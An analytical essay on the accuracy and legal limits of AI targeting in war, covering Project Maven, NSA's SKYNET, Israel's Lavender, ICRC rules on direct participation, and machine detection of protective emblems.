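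The 90% was the confidence the program reported, though people sometimes misread it as a success rate from an earlier test. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result does not show which change caused the errors. Defense One gives neither the number of images nor the kinds of error, so the other 75% could be missed missiles, false alarms or both. The result is most worrying for anyone who hopes to use stated confidence as a safeguard, because most of these errors might still have got through if a user had accepted only answers with a confidence above 80%.

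Project Maven had the same problem outside the laboratory. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the early models were not adapted to the country, the snow or the tanks, and they also performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

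The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60% of the time, but Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Air Force Times gives the same overall figures for "objects" in general, and says Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

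In this comparison the humans did much better than the machine, so the Maven team member who told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human" was wrong. But little can be learned about false positives from these figures. If the 60% is Maven's sensitivity, meaning the share of tanks it correctly identified, then it missed four tanks in ten, but it could have mistaken one tractor in 1,000 for a tank or one in five. Neither account includes the soldiers' results in snow, so the size of the human advantage there is unknown. Tanks are also easier to define than insurgents, because whether something is a tank doesn't depend on what its driver is doing.

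These results come from particular versions of the software. Manson told Bateman that in 2022 Maven's users had engineers retrain the algorithms overnight, using new satellite images and the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. A version from 2024 may differ greatly from one in use two years later. NGA says the objectives it has helped commanders with include accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but it gives no figures there.

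*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single reliability score, because results vary so much with the setting. A system that is reliable for one task and one trained user can become unreliable within an hour when a sandstorm hits. Snow can dazzle optical sensors, and thick foliage can hide body heat. The article rightly uses this to reject blanket claims that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to be lawful. By the same reasoning, a good score in one place does not justify deployment in another, so armies have to do a great deal of testing.

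### Small and partly hidden objects

In an image taken from high above, a person may cover very few pixels. If each pixel represents 10 centimetres of ground, a rifle 90 centimetres long is a streak about nine pixels long and perhaps one pixel wide. A shovel handle may look the same. Software can enlarge the streak but cannot recover details that the sensor never recorded. More training images cannot fully solve this, because the two objects produce nearly identical pixel values.

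Partly hidden objects cause a related problem, since the program has to judge from the visible part. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is a practitioner's estimate from the front line. Such misses can lead indirectly to false positives, because a commander who knows about them may ask for a looser threshold, and the program will then also flag more bushes, wrecks and farm machines.

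Small disturbances can also interrupt an otherwise clear view. In trials of drone boats, spray on the camera lens sometimes stopped the algorithm from tracking a ship, according to Manson's interview with Hendrix. If a tracker loses one vessel and picks up another nearby, it may apply the first vessel's label to the second, producing a false positive even though the original identification was correct and nobody has assessed the second vessel.

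Machines can still find things that people overlook. During a live American raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. On another occasion, just before a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. These are single cases, and the testers already knew there was someone to find in the shepherd's video. They show that a machine can detect a person quickly, but not that it can tell whether the person is a shepherd or a fighter.

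### What Maven's error counts add

Two reports on Maven's early accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% in identifying people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year it labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

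Both figures could be right. If 80% was the share of real objects the program named correctly, the program could still have drawn boxes around so many clouds and rocks that most of its detections were false. The reports may also describe different places or versions, since Trajectory Magazine puts the first deployment in the Middle East and Manson puts it in Somalia. Only Kraus's figure measures precision, which must have been below 50%.

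*Point, click, destroy* gives a more recent figure, reporting that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, searching 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections, but the highest number of possible targets shared with Ukraine in a single day was 267. People evidently removed many errors before passing targets on, though calculating Maven's precision would also require the number of correct detections and the area searched. An incorrect detection does not necessarily put a civilian in danger, since it may be a rock that an analyst quickly dismisses.

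Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that testing the software alone would not be enough, even with complete figures. They write mainly about large language models, which process text and which the US military now uses in targeting alongside image recognition. They argue that tests on a fixed set of questions reveal little about what happens when operators have to check thousands of outputs in a hurry, and they want states to test the model together with its data, its users and the pace of the users' work. Image recognition needs the same kind of testing, because whether Maven's ten errors per square kilometre lead to wrong strikes depends on the people who check its output.

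### The same mistake in every copy

Copies of the same program will normally give the same image the same label, while human crews may disagree. Suppose 100 crews each meet a certain kind of water truck, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. About five will be wrong, and it is almost impossible that all 100 will be. Suppose instead that copies of one program replace the crews, and there is a 5% chance that the program has learned to confuse this truck with a launcher. The expected number of errors is still five, but the program will probably make either no errors or 100.

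A second check is therefore more useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If a different sensor with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes checks the earlier program's 9 true alarms and 50 false ones, it will confirm about 8 of the true alarms and only two or three of the false ones. About 77% of the confirmed alarms will then be right. If the second check comes from another drone that runs the same program and has much the same view, it may confirm nearly all 59 alarms. The share that are right then stays near 15%, although an officer who sees two drones agree may feel much surer.

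Human errors are not fully independent either. The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul never met, but both treated ambiguous movements as signs of an attack, and armies train their crews to use the same categories. In Uruzgan, however, the imagery analysts reported children, while the Predator crew played down those reports. Two copies of one program would have produced the same result, so there would have been no conflicting report to serve as a warning.

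A repeated fault can be entirely predictable. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. The article blames users who fire them where there are civilian transmitters, because the missile is working as designed. Blaming the user is reasonable when the weakness follows from a simple rule that every user can learn. With a neural network, nobody may know in advance that a blue tarpaulin over a trailer produces the wrong label. An enemy who discovers such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly, for instance by parking decoys that draw fire or making military vehicles look civilian.

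The faster a system generates targets, the more false positives a single fault can produce each day. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in its 2026 war against Iran. No one has published the proportion that a single fault affects, but if it were one in 100, the people who approve strikes would receive about ten wrong targets a day until someone noticed the pattern.

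A fault is easier to correct when every copy of the recogniser shares it. Testers can reproduce the error as often as they like, and one update can remove it from every copy, whereas a commander has to retrain all 100 crews to change their habits. But engineers can only correct errors that someone has noticed, and they need to test each new version on the old cases because an update can also introduce a new fault into every copy.

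## Judging who is a fighter from behaviour and data

A program could always be right that a man on an Afghan hillside has a rifle and still not establish whether he is an insurgent, a village guard or a shepherd. In a counterinsurgency, "fighter" is a legal conclusion about what a person does, for whom and for how long, so two men who look identical on video can differ in legal status.

### The ICRC's tests

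Civilians who directly participate in hostilities lose their protection from attack, but no treaty defines direct participation. The best-known attempt at a definition is the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published in 2009 after several years of meetings with legal experts. It sets out three tests, and an act must pass all of them to count as direct participation.

One test is the threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. Likely harm is enough, so planting a bomb that fails to explode still meets the threshold.

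Under the test of direct causation, the harm must follow from the act in a single step, or the act must be an integral part of a particular operation that causes the harm. A lookout at an ambush participates directly, but a worker in an ammunition factory does not. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly participates directly, while one who drives it from the factory to a port does not.

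The remaining test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act's purpose be to support one side in the conflict by harming the other. This excludes bank robbers who shoot at police and villagers who defend themselves against looting soldiers. The test concerns the purpose of the act rather than the person's private motive, so someone who fights under duress can still lose protection.

These tests apply to civilians who fight now and then. The ICRC treats people differently if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in an armed group preparing, carrying out or commanding attacks. They are no longer civilians, and the enemy may attack them even while they sleep. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can have this function before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight, and so do people who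 only make or smuggle weapons away from any specific operation.

On this view, a farmer who joins an occasional ambush at night regains his protection each time he goes home. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", and the ICRC defends it as an integral part of the law. If he has joined an armed group to fight continuously, he is a lawful target even while working in his field by day.

Many military lawyers object that these rules favour insurgents, because a state's army cook is a lawful target at any time while an armed group's cook remains a civilian. The revolving door was controversial among the ICRC's own experts. Israel's High Court took a broader view in 2006, holding that someone who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks stays targetable during the short rests between them. The ICRC's experts also disagreed about people who build improvised bombs,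 because some thought this could be preparation for a particular attack rather than ordinary weapons production. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with the US Law of War Manual's, which relies less on fixed tests and more on context.

Other experts worried that the rules gave attackers too much freedom. Some feared that allowing an attack on a person returning from an ambush would invite arbitrary killing. A continuous combat function is also hard to prove, since armed groups work in secret and rarely issue membership cards. The ICRC acknowledges this difficulty, which is partly why it rejects membership criteria it considers prone to error, such as family ties or "abstract affiliation".

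The dispute affects what counts as an error by a targeting program. If the program flags a bomb-maker at work in his shop, that is a false positive on the ICRC's view but may be correct on a broader one. An error rate for "fighters" therefore means little without the definition the testers used.

### A man digging beside a road at night

The ICRC's guidance is directly relevant to Schmitt's example of a person with digging tools near a road. Under the guidance, planting a bomb is direct participation, but assembling one in a workshop and storing it there is not. If a drone crew watches a man dig a hole at night, put something in it and cover it up, several facts would help to settle his status.

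| Question | Why it matters | What a camera can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object a bomb? | Burying a water pipe harms nobody | Its shape and size, if it is visible before he buries it |
| Is he putting it in or taking it out? | He may be removing a bomb that insurgents laid | The answer, if the crew has watched from the start |
| Does he know what it is? | The ICRC protects people who are totally unaware of their role | Very little |
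| Whom is it meant to harm, and for whose benefit? | A bomb laid in a criminal feud is not part of the war | Very little |
| Does he fight for an armed group continuously? | If so, he remains a lawful target after he goes home | Earlier sightings, if the crew can be sure they show the same man |
| Has he finished? | An occasional fighter regains protection when the operation is over | Whether he has put his tools away and started doing something else |

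Good camera footage may sometimes be nearly enough to identify a fighter. If the crew sees the man lower an artillery shell into the hole and run a wire to a hiding place, few innocent explanations remain. If the crew can't tell what the object is, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an intercepted call, an informant, or a farmer who knows whose turn it is to use the irrigation channel that night.

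A person digging up an explosive device can also look the same whether or not he is participating in hostilities. In the ICRC's view, clearing an enemy's mines harms that enemy's military operations, so an insurgent who digs up an army's mine is participating in hostilities. But a villager who digs up an insurgent's bomb so that his children can walk to school does the army no harm. To tell them apart, the crew would have to know who laid the device.

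The timing of the strike also matters. The man's participation may begin when he sets out to plant the bomb, and it ends once he has returned, stored or hidden his equipment, and resumed other activities. If the crew identifies him at 2 am but strikes at 8 am, while he is feeding his goats, the attack is lawful under the ICRC's rules only if he has a continuous combat function, which the night's video does not establish.

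Where such questions remain open, the ICRC presumes that he is protected, whether the doubt concerns his conduct or his membership of a group. Like Schmitt, it lets the certainty required vary with the circumstances, including the urgency. Soldiers can often reduce the urgency by closing the road and digging up the object in daylight. Identifying the object is easier than judging the person, although a bomber may escape.

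### Signature strikes

Armed forces were using behaviour to judge who was a fighter long before they had software to do it. In its drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, the United States carried out "signature strikes" on people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. In "personality strikes", it targeted particular people it had already identified.

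The strength of the evidence depends on the signature. Firing a mortar at a base is itself direct participation in hostilities, so a force that sees it does not need to know who the person is. Travelling in an armed convoy or gathering at a remote compound is much weaker evidence, particularly where many civilians own rifles and wedding parties and tribal councils also travel in convoys. The Uruzgan crews' checklist of weapons, men and "tactical" movement worked as a weaker signature of this kind, although that strike was meant to stop a supposed attack.

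Troops who react to an attack often know little about the people they face and have to judge them by their conduct, so the ICRC's experts thought that such operations should generally last only as long as the hostile acts. In their view, forces that plan an attack may strike a group's members when they are not fighting, provided they have solid intelligence about each person's function. A signature strike on people who are only driving or meeting relies on this wider permission for planned attacks, but its evidence may be no better than what troops have in a sudden firefight. A pattern of behaviour could still be good enough if it showed the same person repeatedly taking part in attacks, because the ICRC accepts repeated participation as possible evidence of a continuous combat function.

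A signature is in effect a classifier that people operate by hand. They choose some behaviours, decide how much each one counts and act when the total is high enough. Software can apply the same method to millions of people at once. It can also generate the list of behaviours, but then a lawyer can no longer go through the list and ask why each one is included.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built such a program, called SKYNET, to search phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. NSA analysts described its design and early tests in slides from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces. The program analysed metadata, such as when and where a phone connected to the network and with which other phones, but not what callers said.

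The analysts scanned about 55 million phone identifiers that the NSA had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. They described each phone's behaviour with 80 measurements. A second set of slides, also published by The Intercept, lists behaviours that interested the NSA, including repeatedly visiting particular places, often changing SIM card or handset, often switching the phone off, and only receiving calls.

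The analysts had only seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers. They trained the program on six and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from randomly chosen Pakistani phones, whose owners they assumed to be innocent. They repeated the test with each of the seven left out in turn. A simple version of the program compared every phone with the average courier. A better one used a random forest, which combines the votes of many short chains of yes-or-no questions about the data. For the last version, the analysts added more examples of supposed couriers.

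The table gives the false-alarm rates when the program missed half of the known couriers. The final column multiplies each rate by 55 million.

| Version | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with more examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both drew attention to the figure of 99,000. That figure counts phone identifiers, and one person may use several, so the number of people would be lower. But even the best version would have flagged far more innocent people than couriers. If the data had included 100 couriers, that version would have found 50 of them among about 4,450 flagged phones, so about 99% of the flags would have been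 wrong.

The rates are also doubtful. With seven known couriers, a single phone changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the way it trained the algorithm. To get the extra training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the phone numbers they found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Because the program judged people largely by travel, it would learn the analysts' existing idea of how a courier moves, whether or not that idea was right.

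The analysts thought their approach was promising because 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance. Random choice would have produced fewer than one. The program could therefore find people who resembled the NSA's existing suspects, but some of those suspects may have been innocent, and the result is little evidence about the other 479 phones.

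The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Nextgov points out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist who interviews militants will visit many of the same places as their couriers and may have the same reasons to switch off a phone.

People still disagree about what the NSA did with the scores. The headline of Privacy International's article suggests that SKYNET may have contributed to thousands of deaths in drone strikes. But the slides describe a search for couriers and call the results preliminary. The link to any particular strike is an inference. An intelligence agency may well prefer to follow a courier rather than kill him, because he might lead it to his superiors. If the NSA used the scores only to choose whom to watch, the false alarms invaded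 people's privacy but did not by themselves put anyone on a target list.

SKYNET's designers were looking for couriers, but even a program that found every courier would not have produced a list of lawful targets, because the law requires a finding about a person's function rather than their occupation. Under the ICRC's tests, a courier who delivers orders for a particular attack probably participates directly in hostilities, while one who carries a leader's family letters does not.

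### Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender is much more directly connected to air strikes, and the main dispute is about how far officers relied on it. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on it in April 2024, in an investigation available as the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The investigation is based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used artificial intelligence to find targets during the war in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared these accounts with the Guardian.

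According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of incriminating features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

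At its peak, the officers said, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on the threshold, and B., a senior officer, recalled that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". For about the first two weeks of the war, the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and the army approved its use on a large scale. After that, B. said, he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

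The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It says Lavender only helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called the system "simply a database" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack". It told +972 that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently.

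Parts of this denial are hard to accept. In February 2023, before the war, the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this tool was Lavender or a system built on the same technology. If so, the military did have software that predicted who was a militant. UPI (2024) also questioned the distinction between a database of Hamas operatives and a target list, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

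The denial is stronger on human review. The IDF's statement and the officers' accounts may both be accurate, because an army can require analysts to examine every target while some officers spend 20 seconds on each. Six officers' accounts can't show how common such short reviews were. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

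If the reported error rate of 10% applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The Lieber Institute writes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. The figure of 3,700 is rough, because not everyone on the list was attacked and the army changed the threshold after it checked the sample. A lower threshold would probably have put a larger proportion of civilians on the list.

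Lavender's 10% is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, while SKYNET's 0.18% is the share of innocent people's phones that were wrongly flagged, so the two figures are not comparable. The 3,700 people wrongly flagged by Lavender would be about 0.16% of Gaza's population. The two systems may therefore have had similar false alarm rates. A much smaller share of Lavender's flags would still have been wrong, because militants made up a much larger share of the people it scored.

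The investigation is also unclear about what the checkers counted as an error. In one passage, the sample measured whether people had an "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the 10% were people who did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers there. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, they would have counted those civil defence workers as correct results, and the error rate under the ICRC's definition would have been higher than 10%.

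### Would better data solve the problem?

Better data would remove some errors. Several of the mistakes the officers described were about identity, such as when Lavender flagged someone who shared a militant's name and nickname or was using a militant's old phone. More accurate records of who held each phone would have prevented some of these. In SKYNET's tests, additional examples cut the false-alarm rate by more than 95%, although the way the analysts chose the examples makes the improvement hard to interpret.

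It is much harder to obtain correct labels. Human Rights Watch infers from the 2023 presentation that the Israeli tool used "positive unlabeled learning". The developers give the program a list of people whom they believe to be militants and a much larger group about whom they have no label, which contains both civilians and undiscovered militants. What such a program can learn directly is how likely a person is to be on the list:

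chance of being on the list = chance of being a militant × chance that the officers already know a militant of that kind

The list is a fair guide if officers have identified the same proportion of every kind of militant, but in practice they identify a larger share of some kinds than others. If 500 militants phone one another constantly and 500 leave their phones at home, officers might identify 200 of the first group (40%) and 20 of the second (4%). Someone who behaves like the frequent callers will then score ten times as high as someone who behaves like the others, even if both are equally likely to be militants. The program will miss many of the militants who leave their phones at home, and may flag brothers, neighbours and shopkeepers who often talk by phone with the frequent callers. With more phone records, the program would only reproduce the list more accurately.

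The labels on the list may be wrong too. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers. This made the program more likely to select other people who communicated as civilians do. Human Rights Watch adds that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly and have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank under that definition. It warns that similar definitions in the training data would similarly bias the results.

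A correct label can go out of date. A man who fought last year may have left the group, and the ICRC considers that a civilian's repeated participation in past fighting does not reliably predict what he will do next. A longer record of someone's behaviour can improve a prediction, but under the ICRC's rules a civilian who fights occasionally is protected from attack once he has gone home, even if he will probably fight again.

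A useful check on the labels would need reviewers who had not seen the program's scores, who used sources other than the surveillance data behind them, and who could answer "cannot tell". Suppose they examined 300 flagged people and found 240 fighters, 30 civilians and 30 whose status they could not determine. The error rate would be 10% counting the doubtful cases as fighters and 20% counting them as civilians, as the law presumes. The published accounts of the Lavender sample do not explain how the checkers dealt with such cases.

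Mistakes are harder to find after a strike. The officers told +972 that if Lavender wrongly marked a civilian man, there was no procedure that would have caught the error before the bombing. A bomb that destroys his home may also kill the relatives who could have explained who he was. If the army then records him as a dead militant, as American forces did by default in Operation Haymaker, its records will show a successful strike.

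Zaidan's case shows how a wrong label can hide a wrong score. The NSA's file on him, shown on the slide, listed him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. An analyst who checked the program's result against that file would have concluded that the program had worked.

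## Recognising visible emblems and signals of surrender

It is easier for a machine to recognise signs that a person or place is protected than to work out who belongs to an armed group, because a sign such as the red cross has a fixed shape and a fixed meaning. Some researchers therefore propose that people should keep choosing the targets and that the machine should only be able to stop a strike.

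### A weapon that can only hold back

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) describe "minimally-just" AI. A commander chooses a target and orders the strike. The weapon receives the target's details from outside, and its software cannot choose a different target. As the weapon approaches, the software checks the target area for protective emblems, protected sites such as hospitals and schools, and signs of surrender. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, the weapon abandons the order and follows a preset safe procedure. Otherwise the strike goes ahead.

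The restriction to unexpected emblems keeps the final decision with the planners. If they know that an armed group stores rockets under a roof marked with a red crescent, and have concluded that an attack would be lawful, the weapon does not override their decision. This also means that the weapon can catch an emblem the planners missed, but would not warn them if they had seen a genuine emblem and wrongly dismissed it as a trick.

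Galliott and Scholz present their proposal as a reason not to ban AI in weapons. They interpret a 2017 letter from campaigners to Australia's prime minister as a call for such a ban. A narrower ban on weapons that select their own targets would not affect their proposal. Under the ICRC's definition, a minimally-just weapon is not autonomous, because a human has picked the target.

In an earlier conference version, published in *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott claim that such a system "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action to harm protected persons". That is true only in the sense that the software never starts an attack. If it fails to detect a hospital's emblem, the weapon still hits the hospital as ordered.

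### The ethical governor

Galliott and Scholz contrast their idea with the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, which they treat as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" machine. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes its design for a robot whose own software proposes attacks. Engineers write the laws of war and the rules of engagement as constraints in formal logic that state what the robot must, may or must not do. The governor tests each proposed attack against these constraints. If an attack would break one, the governor blocks it, returns the problem to the planning software for a new plan and warns the operator.

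Both designs restrain force, but a governor needs far more knowledge than a minimally-just weapon, which has to recognise only a handful of signs. A governor has to establish that an attack satisfies every relevant rule, including the rule that civilian deaths must not be excessive relative to the military advantage, so it needs facts about everyone in the area. Those facts cannot be deduced by logic alone. If a recogniser has wrongly labelled a farmer as a bomb-layer, the governor may reason correctly from that label and conclude that the robot is allowed to kill him.

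A minimally-just weapon that misses an emblem carries out a strike that a human had already ordered, whereas a governor working from a wrong label may lead to an attack that no human considered.

Arkin's team built and demonstrated a prototype. The technology writer Paul Hyman wrote that it was "anyone's guess" whether the Pentagon meant to use it. Arkin told him that researchers in his position hand in a finished project and get little or no feedback. Arkin defends the research by arguing that people often fail to tell lawful from unlawful targets in the confusion of battle. He expects robots to become better at it, though he accepts that it is "no simple task".

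*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a later proposal by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, outlines software that would carry out all the legal tests of a commander's targeting process. To test proportionality, it would divide the expected harm to civilians by the expected military advantage and reject any attack if the result exceeded a set limit. The law puts no numbers on either quantity, so human annotators would first have to score many possible outcomes, and a program would learn from their scores how to score new ones. Kwik and colleagues have not built the system, and they concede that distinguishing fighters from civilians may still be very difficult.

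Galliott and Scholz avoid these problems by requiring much less of the machine. But this means a minimally-just weapon would not protect most of the people whom drone crews and soldiers mistake for fighters. The girls cutting grass in Kunar, for example, carried no emblem and were not surrendering.

### The eight cases

Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, set out what can happen when a human operator and a machine that looks for signs of protection assess the same object. Either can prevent the strike, so it goes ahead only if neither sees a sign of protection. Much of the evidence on human error comes from studies of civilian casualties by Larry Lewis, a co-author of the paper.

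| Truth | Operator sees protection | Machine sees protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Yes | Yes | Correct restraint |
| Protected | Yes | No | Correct restraint, thanks to the operator |
| Protected | No | Yes | Correct restraint, thanks to the machine |
| Protected | No | No | Strike on a protected person or object |
| Not protected | Yes | Yes | False protection |
| Not protected | Yes | No | False protection, caused by the operator |
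| Not protected | No | Yes | False protection, caused by the machine |
| Not protected | No | No | Lawful strike |

The humanitarian gain comes entirely from the third row, where the machine detects something the operator has overlooked. Devitt and colleagues call this a safety net, since the machine takes nothing away from what the operator would have done anyway. It would matter most in attacks launched at short notice, when there is little time to consult a no-strike list. They report that most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen were of this kind.

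A machine used as a second check catches more of an operator's oversights when the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose an operator considers 1,000 protected objects and overlooks 10% of them, and the machine overlooks 20%. If their errors are independent, the machine also misses 20 of the operator's 100 oversights. The failure rate drops from 10% to 2%, even though the machine is worse at the job than the operator.

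Now suppose that darkness caused 80 of the operator's 100 oversights, and that the machine misses the same 80 objects for the same reason. The machine still misses 200 objects in total, so the other 120 are spread over the remaining 920, a miss rate of 13%. It therefore catches about 17 of the operator's other 20 oversights, and about 83 protected objects are still struck. The machine lowers the failure rate only from 10% to 8.3%, although its overall error rate and the operator's are the same as before.

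In general,

chance that both miss = chance that the operator misses × chance that the machine misses what the operator missed.

A developer who reports only that the machine finds 80% of emblems has not shown how well it performs on the cases that human operators got wrong. To measure that, testers would have to run the machine on those cases.

The benefit of the safety net also depends on operators staying as careful as before. If they relax because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes, some of that benefit is lost. If the machine misses 20% of protected objects and its errors are independent of the operators' errors, operators would have to overlook half of all protected objects before the combination became as bad as a careful operator alone. In the example with darkness, a much smaller lapse would be enough to cancel the benefit.

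### The cost of false protection

An armed force also has to consider the lawful attacks that the machine would stop by mistake. Devitt and colleagues think natural errors of this kind should be infrequent, but they give no rate. Even if the rate is low, most alarms may be false because few ordered strikes are aimed at a marked hospital, just as most alarms were false on a road with few hostile vehicles.

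Suppose a force orders 1,000 strikes, five of which would hit marked objects whose markings the operators have overlooked. A machine that detects 80% of emblems would stop four of these five. If it also wrongly detects an emblem in 5% of the other cases, it would stop about 50 lawful strikes. More than nine in ten of its interventions would then be mistakes, and commanders might well ask for a way to switch it off. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would stop about five lawful strikes while still stopping the same four strikes on marked objects, which many commanders would find easier to accept.

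The right response to an alarm depends on the stakes. At the higher false-alarm rate, an object that triggers an alarm still has a 93% chance of being a lawful target. If we crudely weigh the value of a strike against the harm of a mistake, the alarm should stop the attack only if the harm would be more than about 12 times the value. A mistaken strike is more likely to do that much harm if it hits a hospital full of patients than if it hits an empty truck.

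A drone that can circle for a few minutes while someone checks the image does not have to resolve a doubtful case by calculation alone, but a missile in flight cannot wait. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a missile could destroy itself when it detects a protected site, while a drone could ask its operator to confirm the attack. Because a false alarm would destroy the missile, it needs a much lower false-alarm rate than the drone. It also needs a safe place for its wreckage to fall.

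### What the sensor has to see

Devitt and colleagues show that Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, can recognise emblems in good conditions. In video of a mobile military hospital, it drew boxes around tents and trucks, and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. When a "red cross" box lies inside a "tent" box, a simple rule can label the tent as carrying the emblem. The images show that the method can work, but measuring how often it does would require a count of missed crosses and false detections.

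Distance is one reason a system might not recognise an emblem. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres, a red cross one metre wide spans 10 pixels, and each of its arms is about three pixels thick. From five times as far away, with the same camera and zoom, the cross is only two pixels by two and looks like a pink smudge. A larger emblem or a narrower view helps, but a narrower view can leave out other things, such as children playing nearby.

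The visibility of an emblem also depends on the viewing angle. A five-metre cross painted flat on a roof looks five metres long from directly above, but less than 90 centimetres from top to bottom from a missile approaching at 10 degrees above the horizontal. An emblem on the side of an ambulance is not visible to a drone directly overhead. Vehicles and buildings therefore need emblems on several surfaces.

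Hinck and colleagues estimate that sensors can recognise predefined signs at about 100 metres, though they describe their figures as rough and dependent on conditions. A good camera can recognise a large enough sign from farther away. But if a missile's seeker were limited to 100 metres, a missile flying at 250 metres a second would have 0.4 seconds to detect the emblem and turn away.

Cloud and dust can hide an emblem from both people and machines. At night, many armed forces use infrared sensors, and Devitt and colleagues warn that a coloured marking may not stand out in infrared images. Red and white paint at the same temperature give off nearly the same amount of heat, so the cross blends into its background on thermal video. Some contrast may last into the evening if the sun has warmed the two colours differently.

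Changing either the emblem or the sensor can address this problem. Hinck and colleagues point out that the rules under Additional Protocol I already provide for emblems that infrared devices can detect. A hospital could, for example, make the cross from a material that gives off less heat than the roof around it. A weapon could carry an ordinary camera as well as a thermal one, which would help by day and under street lamps. Electronic emblems would work without a clear view, but both the protected party and the attacker would need equipment.

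### World Central Kitchen, April 2024

The Israeli attack on World Central Kitchen, an American charity that provides meals in emergencies, is a good test of what an emblem detector could do. On the night of 1 April 2024, a drone fired on three of the charity's cars in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven people. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes the convoy as "visibly marked". The Israeli military said after an inquiry that its forces had wrongly believed the cars carried gunmen, and that the drone's operators could not see the charity's logo on the roofs in the dark.

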